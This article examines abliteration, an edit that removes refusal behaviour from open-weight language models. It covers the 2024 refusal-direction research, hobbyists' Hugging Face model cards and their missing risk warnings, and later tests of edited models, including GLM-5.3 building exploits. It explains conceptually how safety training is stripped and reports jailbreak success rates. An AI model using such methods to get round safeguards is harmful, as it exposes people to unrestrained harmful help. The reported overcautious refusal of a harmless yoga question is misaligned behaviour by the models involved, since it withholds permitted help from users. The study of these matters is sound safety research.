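# Abliterated Models on Hugging Face: Their 2024 Model Cards and the Spread of Refusal Removal

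## Refusal training in open-weight models and the 2024 refusal-direction experiment

Abliteration edits a language model so that it stops refusing requests. It applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The edit permanently changes those parameters so that the model can no longer produce an internal pattern associated with refusing. In May 2024, hobbyists began publishing abliterated copies of Meta's Llama 3 on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, and one of them coined the name. The underlying technique came from researchers studying how refusal works inside a model, who had posted their findings a few weeks earlier.

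### Weights, model cards and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences of releasing them. Users can adapt the model to purposes the developer never planned, usually with far less skill and computing power than they would need to train a new one. They can also run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, which matters in healthcare and finance. The developer can no longer see or control what they do with it.

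A released model normally comes with a model card, a page that describes its origin, intended use, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the format to discourage people from using models in settings for which they are poorly suited. On Hugging Face, the card is the front page of the repository that holds the model's files. Whoever uploads the model writes the card, whether the model is a company's release or a hobbyist's altered copy.

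Developers train a chat model to refuse after it has learned language and facts from large amounts of text. *Llama 2* (2023), a paper from Meta, describes this process for the predecessor of Llama 3. Meta collected prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, paired them with safe replies and trained the model on the pairs. It then built a second model to score answers for safety and used the scores to push the chat model toward safer ones. Meta also had the chat model answer prompts that opened with an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed, so that it would show the same caution without being told to.

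All of this training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. It teaches the model a tendency to refuse, but the knowledge behind the refused answer usually remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies so far suggest leaving whole scientific fields out of the training text can create a fairly durable safeguard, but filtering aimed at a tendency such as refusal does not.

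A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement the model's refusals by filtering prompts and answers, watching for misuse, enforcing its rules and withdrawing a faulty version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025, when outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that the company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Users can switch off any filter that ships with open weights, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded, even by deleting the files from Hugging Face. NTIA cites a model that Mistral AI, a French developer, released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. The remaining safeguards are the license, which is hard to enforce, and the refusal training inside the weights.

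In 2023, researchers showed that a small amount of further training could undo refusal training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on one graphics processor (GPU) for under $200. The number of harmful requests it refused, out of 783, fell from 744 to 5, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. *Shadow Alignment* (2023) reported similar success across eight models from five organizations, using 100 harmful examples and one hour of GPU time. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safety training, though to a lesser extent, so users could do it by accident.

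Lermen and colleagues did not publish their altered weights or training data, and they urged developers to test for this kind of tampering before releasing a model, because released weights cannot be recalled. Defenses have since improved somewhat, but Casper and colleagues still hold that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. They expect tamper resistance, at most, to make removing them laborious.

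### The refusal-direction experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how models produce refusals. They first looked for a "refusal circuit", a set of components that jointly produce refusals, and traced its rough outline but learned little from it. They then looked for a broader pattern in the model's activity and found one. They announced the result in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), followed in June.

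As a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Suppose the list had only two numbers and the first stood for refusal. If a harmful request puts the model in the state (3, 4), suppressing the refusal direction changes the state to (0, 4), which removes the part that would have led to a refusal and leaves the rest unchanged. The group suppressed the direction in running models and also showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect. Hobbyists came to call the permanent version abliteration.

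The paper covers 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from a public test set whose ten categories include fraud, malware and disinformation. They scored the answers by counting stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and separately by using a classifier from Meta to judge whether each answer was safe.

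The unaltered models refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the set. The paper prints exact figures for Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama 3 models. Its share of refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and its share of answers judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. After suppression, at least 14 of the 100 answers contained no refusal but were still judged safe, so a model that has stopped refusing does not always provide what the request asked for.

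The group also ran the test in reverse, adding the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse those as well. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction might have stopped refusals only by breaking something that refusal depends on. But adding it also produces refusals, so the direction seems to help cause them.

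Results varied more in a harder comparison, which used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The permanently edited Qwen models complied in 78 to 84 percent of cases. The edited Llama 2 models complied in only 4 to 23 percent when they ran with Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, and in 61 to 80 percent without it. The two edited Qwen models tested with Meta's prompt complied at much the same rate as before, so the prompt's wording does not explain the gap between the model families. Llama 2 apparently retained some capacity to refuse when instructed. Developers cannot rely on this capacity, because whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its instructions.

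### What the edit did to general ability

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks on every model before and after removing refusals, to check whether the edit damaged the models' other abilities. On five of the benchmarks, the average loss was below one percentage point, and for most models it was indistinguishable from noise. The table gives scores before and after the edit for six of the 13 models on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

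| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |

Qwen 7B is the clearest exception, losing more than six points in mathematics. Yi 34B also lost ground on MMLU and on a test of commonsense reasoning. On TruthfulQA, scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The authors attribute this to the benchmark's many questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise,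 while the edited version offered reasons why governments might hide the truth.

Part of that loss may come from the crudeness of the method. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) located refusal directions with a more precise technique and reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40 percent on average. Scores still fell in every model they tested, so the link between refusing and correcting a false premise is probably at least partly real.

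### The decision to publish

Both versions of the work discuss whether it should have been released. In April the group wrote that it did not see disclosure "as introducing new risk", because cheap further training could already remove refusals and the developers of all the models in the study had also released versions without safety training. In the June paper, the group put the cost of altering a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5 and accepted that the method "marginally lowers the bar", but maintained that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. The group thought the danger from the models of the time was probably low but could become significant as models improved, and it wanted policymakers to know before then how fragile the safeguards were.

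The argument is sound but incomplete, because at $200 price was hardly the main obstacle. The earlier method needed a set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which Lermen and colleagues had withheld. The new method needed no harmful answers, and the group behind it published the code. Within weeks, a hobbyist known as FailSpy was sharing edited copies of Llama 3. None of this shows that harm followed. The experiment measured how models respond to test requests, so we cannot infer from it who will download an altered model, what they will ask it, or whether the answers would help them do anything that a search engine would not.

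### Whether refusal is a single direction

The experiment also does not establish that every model refuses in the same way. Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and warned that the finding might not apply to larger, proprietary or future models. They were also unsure what the direction represents, since it might stand for "harm" or "danger" and only indirectly for refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on the safety of models in many languages, summarizes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that distinguishes a direction tracking whether a request is harmful from another tracking whether the model refuses. A model can still represent a request as harmful internally after it has stopped refusing.

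Wollschläger and colleagues dispute that a single direction controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In the two-number example, this would mean that the first number, the second, or any positive mixture of them could control refusal. They also found several directions that are independent in the sense that suppressing one barely changes how strongly another is present. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, suppressing four or more of these together removed more refusals than suppressing the original direction. They note that they optimized all their directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions may exist.

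In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model refuses dangerous requests in the same way as requests that are incomplete or beyond its abilities. They compared 11 categories of refusal in three models, including Llama 3 8B, and found a different refusal direction for most of them. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and only the style of the refusal varied. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction for any one category turned between 14 and 39 percent of the refusals in a common test pool into answers. Removing a single direction drawn from all the categories together turned 69.5 percent into answers.

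These findings correct the theory more than they weaken the practical result. If refusal has several components, an edit that targets one may leave others working, and edited copies of different models may differ in how much they still refuse. But the components overlap enough for one well-chosen edit to remove most refusals in the models researchers have examined. Joad and colleagues studied models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, where refusal may depend on more redundant mechanisms.

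## What the 2024 model cards say about the models and their risks

### FailSpy's Llama 3 cards

FailSpy published *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, an edited copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 7 May 2024, ten days after Arditi and colleagues posted their findings. The edit history shows that FailSpy wrote the model card that day and revised it once the same day. In the card, FailSpy named Meta's chat model as the source, credited the researchers' post for the method and encouraged people to read it. FailSpy wrote that the edit altered certain weights to "inhibit" refusal and otherwise left the model as Meta had tuned it. The model came with no guarantee, and FailSpy warned that it might still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics.

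The card has one warning with its own heading, a "Quirkiness awareness notice". In it, FailSpy wrote that the model might have odd side effects, because the method was new and FailSpy had not tested the result extensively, and asked users to post any quirks on the repository's discussion page. The cautions about side effects and leftover refusals concern ways the model might disappoint the person running it. FailSpy did not mention the possibility that someone might use the model to hurt other people, or say which uses it was suitable or unsuitable for.

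FailSpy also shared the code in the repository of a 70-billion-parameter version, and mentioned having edited Microsoft's Phi-3 in the same way. In the card, FailSpy calls this the "most primitive" form of the technique and, from the first day, asked anyone who improved on it to share the result.

A second 8B version followed within two weeks. FailSpy released it under the name of Cognitive Computations, an online community that publishes uncensored models, which are models altered by any method to refuse less. In the *Model Card for Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2*, FailSpy reported using more data to locate the refusal direction and called the new model "MUCH better" at answering directly, without even a disclaimer. The card thus promoted the absence of moralizing, a fault that the first card had said might remain. A disclaimer is sometimes the only part of an answer that tells a reader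 something is dangerous, but FailSpy did not discuss what users might lose without it. FailSpy also gave no figures for the improvement. The card still describes the method as "new and untested" and repeats the caution that the model may refuse some requests.

Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, dates version 3 of the 8B model to 20 May in its listing, *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3* (2024). The card's text comes from copies that other people uploaded with the model. The part FailSpy wrote is identical in two of these copies, a compressed version on Hugging Face titled *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3* and Iambackup's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*.

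On this card, FailSpy explains the word "abliterated" as a combination of "ablation", researchers' term for removing a feature from a model to see what changes, and "obliterated". FailSpy called it a "fun play-on-words", made up to distinguish these models from uncensored ones that people had produced by further training. Further training can change many of a model's behaviors at once, whereas FailSpy considered the edit "much more surgical", able to remove one behavior with little data while keeping the original model's knowledge. FailSpy presents refusing user requests as undesirable behavior, and for someone who sees refusal as a defect, a notice about side effects covers everything that could go wrong.

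FailSpy described the result as "uncensored in the purest form I can manage", with no other behavior new or changed. The evidence did not support so strong a claim. Arditi and colleagues soon reported that the same kind of edit lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a test of common falsehoods. FailSpy also kept the notice about quirks and wrote that the refined method "seems to have induced fewer hallucinations", but an edit that changed only refusal would have induced none. FailSpy had dropped the first card's admission that testing had not been extensive, without adding any test results.

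The card also mistakenly describes the 8B model as identical, apart from refusals, to "the original 70B instruct model". FailSpy probably wrote the version 3 text for the 70B model and reused it, since the same sentence on the first card had "8B", and the version 3 text goes on to explain why the 70B model had no second version. A reader of the 8B card therefore cannot tell whether FailSpy had noticed the improvement in hallucinations in the 8B model or the 70B model.

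FailSpy released version 3.5 of the 70B model on 28 May, according to Featherless's listing for *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024). FailSpy's collection, *Latest gen of the abliterated models I've produced*, includes both this version and version 3 of the 70B model. The three 8B releases and version 3.5 are all tagged with Meta's Llama 3 license.

People who redistributed the models tended to copy the cards too. Whoever made the compressed, or quantized, copy of version 3 added a table of memory requirements above FailSpy's text but no warning. Many people first encounter a model through quantized copies, because they run on ordinary computers, and this copy's card had the same omissions as the original.

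### Labonne's cards and article

Later that month, Maxime Labonne, who publishes models and tutorials on Hugging Face, applied FailSpy's code to Daredevil-8B, a model he had built by merging others. He uploaded the result, *Daredevil-8B-abliterated* (2024), on 26 May and revised its card nine times in four days, according to the edit history. A compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face preserves the card's text. On the card, Labonne gave credit more carefully than FailSpy had, thanking the researchers by name, along with FailSpy, and linking the researchers' post.

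Labonne also stated a purpose, which FailSpy had not done. He wrote that the model is uncensored and that people can use it for anything "that doesn't require alignment, like role-playing". Alignment here means the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, including when it refuses requests. This is the closest either author's 2024 cards come to limiting use. It implies that the model would be a poor choice for applications that do require alignment, but Labonne did not name any, so a developer building a homework helper, for example, would have to work out alone that it was one of them.

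Labonne uploaded NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated the next day. He had trained the edited model further, on examples of better and worse answers, to restore abilities that the edit had damaged. In the card, as reproduced in the re-upload *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated-GGUF* on Hugging Face, he called the result "an excellent uncensored model", wrote that it outperformed Meta's own chat model in his tests and repeated the line about role-playing. He documented his testing far better than FailSpy did, giving scores for his models and several rivals, but all of the scores measure general ability or truthfulness. He did not report how often either model still refused, or what it produced when it complied.

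Over the following weeks, the license tag on Labonne's *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated* card changed from the catch-all "other" to the tag for Meta's Llama 3 license. Labonne revised the card on 23 June, between the two snapshots that show the change, and probably corrected the tag then. The Daredevil repository kept "other". In a later copy of the *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated* card on Hugging Face, Labonne also thanks five people or groups for making compressed versions. The card had grown as the model spread, but it still had no statement about risk.

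Labonne did address risk elsewhere, in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), an article he published on Hugging Face on 13 June that brought the technique to a wider audience. He opened by calling refusal a safety feature "crucial for preventing misuse", but one that makes a model less flexible. He concluded that abliteration shows "the fragility of safety fine-tuning" and "raises ethical considerations", which he did not specify. The article is a tutorial between these passages. He also recommended NeuralDaredevil as an improvement on Meta's model for people who "don't need censorship".

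The article shows that Labonne knew what refusals were for. He could have put its sentence about misuse on the NeuralDaredevil card, where people deciding whether to download the model would have seen it, but neither copy of the card includes it. Someone who found the model through a search or a leaderboard would have learned that it was good at role-playing and scored well on benchmarks, but would have had to read the article to learn that Labonne considered the missing feature crucial.

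### Meta's card for the original model

The original model's card includes some of what these cards leave out. Meta's card for Llama 3, released on 18 April 2024, describes the chat versions as suited to assistant-like conversation in English, for commercial or research use. It lists unlawful uses and anything prohibited by Meta's acceptable use policy as out of scope. The policy, which is on the same page, covers violence, weapons, malware, fraud, harassment and encouragement of self-harm, among other things. Meta also tells people how to report risky content that the model generates, whereas FailSpy asked for reports of quirks.

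In a section on responsibility and safety, Meta says it took steps to limit misuse, but that no general-purpose model will meet every developer's safety preferences by default. It therefore expects developers to add their own protections and offers two tools to help, Llama Guard 2 and Code Shield. It describes some trade-off between helpfulness and alignment as "likely unavoidable" and leaves developers to decide how to balance the two for their application and audience.

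FailSpy or Labonne could cite that last passage in their defense. If Meta accepts that refusing too much has drawbacks and lets developers choose the balance, then a model with its refusals removed might count as one such choice. But Meta also asked developers, as a condition, to stay alert to the remaining risks and to use additional safety tools where their application needed them. FailSpy and Labonne removed a protection, released the model to strangers whose applications and audiences they could not know, and did not suggest a replacement in their cards.

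Meta's policy also requires users of Llama 3 to tell end users about any "known dangers" of their AI system. It is debatable whether this applies to an abliterated model's card. FailSpy disclosed in the opening lines that refusals had been removed, and anyone who understands what refusals do can infer the danger. But describing a change doesn't explain its possible consequences, and someone new to the field could read FailSpy's cards without realizing that the refused requests included requests for help with violence. The clause fits a company running a public chatbot more naturally than a hobbyist sharing files with other hobbyists, since "end users" usually means the people who use a finished product.

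### Warnings on earlier and later uncensored models

Hobbyists had been publishing uncensored models for at least a year before abliteration, and some wrote about misuse. The best-known is Eric Hartford, who works with Cognitive Computations. His *Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored* dates from 18 May 2023, according to Featherless's listing for *QuixiAI/Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored* (2023). He trained it on conversations from which he had removed refusals and moralizing. "An uncensored model has no guardrails," he wrote on the card. He told users that they were responsible for whatever they did with it, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car, and that publishing the model's output was the same as publishing their own words.

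Hartford repeated this warning on the Hugging Face card for a retrained version of WizardLM, another open-weight model. He added, next to a statement about responsibility, that the underlying LLaMA model had "inherent ethical beliefs", so filtering the later training data could not produce a "truly uncensored" model. FailSpy gave a similar caution about leftover refusals, next to a request for feedback.

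The closest precedent is the April 2024 card for *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b*, by Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes, a Llama 3 model from the community that would soon host FailSpy's second version. Hartford warned that the model would comply with any request, "even unethical ones", advised developers to add their own alignment layer before offering it as a service, and told users they were responsible for anything they created with it. According to the Featherless listing for *dphn/dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b* (2024), the smaller model in the series appeared on 20 April, two days after Meta released Llama 3. An example of such a warning therefore already existed when FailSpy wrote the May cards.

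Hartford explains the position behind his warnings in an essay, *Uncensored Models*. He accepts that a chatbot on a public website should resist dangerous questions, and he does not consider spreading bomb-making instructions a worthy goal. He objects to one company's values governing every model. He argues that people in different cultures and political camps should have models that suit them, and that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. He also thinks that a program running on his own computer should obey him, and that a developer who wants to build in different values must start with an unaligned model. The advice on the Dolphin card follows from this last argument, since Hartford treats an uncensored model as a component to which someone else will add safeguards.

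The argument about ownership is weaker than the others because it considers only the owner. The comparison with guns and cars is weaker too. Many governments require a license to own a gun or drive a car, and carmakers have to meet safety standards, so the comparison could equally support rules for distributors of uncensored models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a program that automates abliteration, was still defending it in May 2026, in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. He said criminals use AI models because models are "tools".

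Later cards vary. On the card for *Qwen3-8B-abliterated*, an edited version of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Labonne describes the model as a research project to understand how refusals work. He calls it "fairly experimental" and cautions that it may not turn out as well as expected. Like FailSpy's warning, this one is about quality, not misuse, although Labonne had by then written publicly about both.

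Other publishers are more explicit. Rootkit7's card for *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-abliterated* includes a "Research / dual-use notice" stating that the model has reduced safety refusals and is intended for security research and the study of abliteration. The card for *LFM2.5 8B A1B Uncensored* on Hugging Face rules out "production deployment or harmful use" and gives counts of refusals before and after the edit, which would have been useful on the 2024 cards. The publisher of *Qwen3.5 122B A10B abliterated*, on FriendliAI's hosting service, claims to have reduced refusals mainly for adult and creative content, so that the model still directs people who mention self-harm toward help. A more generic notice on *Huihui Qwen3.5 27B Claude 4.6 Opus abliterated exl3 6bpw*, also on FriendliAI, makes users responsible for testing the model, adding safeguards and obeying the law. It seems to come from whoever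 compressed the model, not whoever edited it.

The warnings on these cards differ in content. Hartford assigns responsibility, Rootkit7 states a purpose, and the publisher of the 122B model describes which refusals should remain. Only this last warning describes how the model will behave, and users can check that description. These cards are too few to show that warnings have become more common since 2024.

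### How much the omission matters

FailSpy's and Labonne's cards describe the removal of a safety feature but not when its absence would be dangerous, so they fall short of the format's original purpose, which was to steer people away from unsuitable uses. A possible defense is that hobbyists write cards in their spare time, often in a few lines, and if most never mention risk, it seems unfair to single out these two.

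Model cards commonly omit risk warnings, but that custom is a weaker excuse here than it would be for most models. Someone who uploads a compressed copy of Llama 3 is not trying to change how it handles dangerous requests, but FailSpy and Labonne uploaded their models because of that change. Hartford had also shown, on models with the same purpose and in the same community, that a warning takes three or four sentences. In FailSpy's favor, the cards describe the edit candidly and link to the post in which Arditi and colleagues discussed whether publishing the method created new risk.

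A better defense of leaving out a warning is that it would have stopped nobody who wanted to do harm. Such a person is looking for a model without refusals, and Hartford's promise of compliance with unethical requests advertises the model as much as it warns about it. But a warning could have helped people with no bad intentions, such as a developer who chooses a model for a public chatbot because it ranks well on a leaderboard. They needed the Dolphin card's sentence about adding safeguards first. FailSpy and Labonne could easily have included it, and Labonne's remark about alignment is too vague to replace it.

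A fuller warning would also have described the model's tone. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with the bubbly enthusiasm of an ordinary assistant. He worried more about this encouragement than about the information itself, especially for someone isolated. His account is an impression from demonstrations rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with FailSpy's goal of removing refusal and leaving everything else as Meta trained it. What remains includes a friendly, encouraging tone, which the model can then use when answering requests it would once have declined.

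## What tests of the modified models found

FailSpy and Labonne claim in their model cards that the edited model no longer refuses and that it is otherwise as capable as the original. Other people can check both claims, but each needs its own evidence. So does the claim that the edited model is dangerous, which discussions of abliteration often treat as proven by the other two. A model that rarely refuses may still give poor answers, and benchmark scores don't show whether someone could do harm with them.

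### Labonne's benchmark scores

FailSpy gave no scores on the 2024 cards, but Labonne did. The Hugging Face copy of his card for NeuralDaredevil, the version he trained further after the edit, has results for four groups of tests: AGIEval, which uses exam questions; GPT4All, which mostly tests common sense and reading; TruthfulQA; and Bigbench, a collection of reasoning problems.

| Model | Average | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench |
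|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daredevil-8B | 55.87 | 44.13 | 73.52 | 59.05 | 46.77 |
| Daredevil-8B, abliterated | 55.06 | 43.29 | 73.33 | 57.47 | 46.17 |
| NeuralDaredevil-8B | 55.87 | 43.73 | 73.60 | 59.36 | 46.80 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.34 | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 |

Abliteration lowered Daredevil-8B's average score by 0.81 points. After further training, the resulting model, NeuralDaredevil, matched the original average exactly, but it regained only about half of the drop in its exam score. A gain on TruthfulQA made up the rest.

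The average also omits tests outside the four groups, so a loss on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, does not lower it. In his June article, Labonne wrote that the further training had not improved the model's GSM8K score, and suggested adding more mathematics to the training data. The card gives NeuralDaredevil's GSM8K score, 71.8, but not Daredevil-8B's for comparison.

NeuralDaredevil outscored Meta's chat model, as Labonne said, but Daredevil-8B had the same lead before he removed its refusals. FailSpy's version 3 is a better test of the edit because FailSpy edited Meta's model directly and did no further training. Labonne scored that version at 51.21, 0.13 points below the original. This supports FailSpy's claim to have kept the model's general knowledge, though the score doesn't measure safety.

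### How many refusals remain

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tried four abliteration programs, including FailSpy's, on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. FailSpy's program worked on only five of them, because the research software it depends on did not support the rest. Young then edited eight of the models with a different program, which searches automatically for effective settings, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

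After the edit, Zephyr 7B refused 2 of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B 24, Qwen 2.5 7B 42 and StableLM 2 12B 54. All four still refused some requests, as FailSpy had cautioned an edited model might. Young suggests that Zephyr's training method made its refusals especially easy to remove, but its developers had not trained it with safety in mind, so it may have refused little to begin with.

These counts probably overstate how much the models still refused. Young's software recorded a refusal whenever an answer contained a word or phrase such as "sorry" or "illegal", and edited models often give a warning and then answer anyway. When Young checked 900 answers both ways, the word search classed 72.2 percent as non-refusals and a trained classifier classed 95.7 percent as non-refusals. The error can also run in the other direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young 2026) compared word searches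 with an automatic judge on a larger set of models and found that the two methods agreed on average but differed by about seven points for a typical model. A card that reports "3 refusals out of 100" without explaining how its author counted them is therefore less precise than it looks.

Anthropic found fewer remaining refusals in a much larger model. In September 2026, its researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the tests, reports that GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before its weights were edited and 2 to 12 percent afterward. In a separate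 simulation, the edited model complied in all 50 trials. Two techniques that left the weights unchanged succeeded in 64 and 92 percent of trials, so someone who wanted the model's help would usually not have needed to edit it.

The same three attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models, but only one, a cover story, tested Claude's refusal training. Of the other two, one requires editing the model's weights, which Claude's users cannot do, and Claude's interface blocks the other.

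### What else the edit changes

In Young's 2025 tests, scores fell most in school mathematics. After the automated program edited Yi 1.5 9B, the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 70.9 to 52.1, far more than chance could explain. DeepSeek 7B lost 4.5 points, and Mistral 7B lost almost none. But two simpler programs left Yi's score at 70.5 and 72.4, and lowered GSM8K scores across the three models by less than 0.3 points on average.

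Young thinks refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some internal components. That could explain the fall, but it leaves unclear why the simpler programs did no such damage to the same model. Their edits may have been more precise, or they may have removed fewer refusals. Young did not compare the programs at equal levels of refusal removal, so a small loss of ability could reflect either one. Young recommends that future studies make this comparison.

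He also measured how much each edit changed the way a model began its answers to harmless prompts, which a precise edit should barely affect. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek 7B changed little. Qwen 2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B changed a lot, and they also still refused most often. Both of the cards' claims would have been wrong for those two models.

Young found in the 2026 study that a small change in how a model's answers begin does not guarantee that the model has kept its abilities. He also cites research in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions than the originals on a task that the originals had never refused. Ability benchmarks would miss this change, since a model can become more optimistic and still score well.

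GLM-5.3 is the best recent evidence that a capable model can keep most of its abilities after refusal removal. According to Vonk, Anthropic found no drop in its performance on science questions after the edit. Science questions are only one kind of task, but they matter because damage to the model's knowledge would also have made its answers to harmful requests less useful.

### Whether newer models resist the edit

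In his 2026 study, Young tested a claim by the developer of a newer editing method that standard abliteration works easily on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If that is true, model developers might be getting better at protecting refusals, intentionally or not.

Young compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Four pairs were mid-sized models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, and the fifth was a pair of small Qwen models. The newer models came out 9 to 23 months after the older ones. He edited all ten with several standard methods and with the newer method, allowing each the same number of attempts and rejecting edits that changed the answers to harmless prompts too much. He then gave every edited model 972 harmful requests that had not been used to choose the edit, and used an automatic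 judge to identify refusals. He counted removal as harder if the newer model in a pair still refused more than the older one.

Refusal removal had not become consistently harder. With the standard methods, newer releases retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. With the newer method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the OLMo family's increase, with the standard methods, was clearly larger than the variation Young would expect between repeated runs. The newer Gemma model also seemed more resistant to those methods, but that result came from requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, it was less resistant than the older Gemma.

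The newer model may have kept more refusals because it refused more before the edit, or because an unrelated design change made the edit less effective, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that its safety training was more durable. Young also ran the newer method only once on most of the models and allowed 100 attempts per edit, so the study does not show what someone with more time could achieve. Nobody had checked the automatic judge against human readers on edited models. Even with these limits, the results are a reason not to conclude from one pair of models that safeguards are improving, since another pair or another set of requests could give the opposite answer.

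Young published 41 of the 46 edited models from the study that he had prepared for release on Hugging Face and withheld the other five, all versions of Gemma 2 27B. He did not release another ten, which he had made only to see how much results varied between runs. Licensing seems a more likely reason than danger for withholding the Gemma 2 models, because he published edited versions of their successor, Gemma 4 31B. In the 2025 study, he had published edited models only when the original model's license was permissive and offered the others to verified researchers on request.

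In 2025, Young defended publication by arguing that the programs and many edited models were already public, so a determined attacker would gain nothing from what he released. Arditi and colleagues had made a similar argument the year before. The argument is stronger for publishing measurements than for publishing models. Other researchers need the edited weights to check his results, but they could get them on request, as he had already arranged for models with restrictive licenses. Publishing the weights openly also serves people who only want an uncensored model.

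### Whether the edited models are dangerous

Removing refusals lets a model use abilities it already has, but gives it few new ones. Young describes an experiment in which suppressing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study he cites, abliterated coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their success depended on their size, so a small model without refusals may agree to a task and then do it badly.

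GLM-5.3 is far more competent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find software vulnerabilities. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. That compares with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly because of its hacking ability. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

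CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but about four months behind the best American models. Vonk points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risks of a cheap open one. That is a reason for others to repeat the tests, but CAISI's separate assessment makes it hard to dismiss the central finding that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking.

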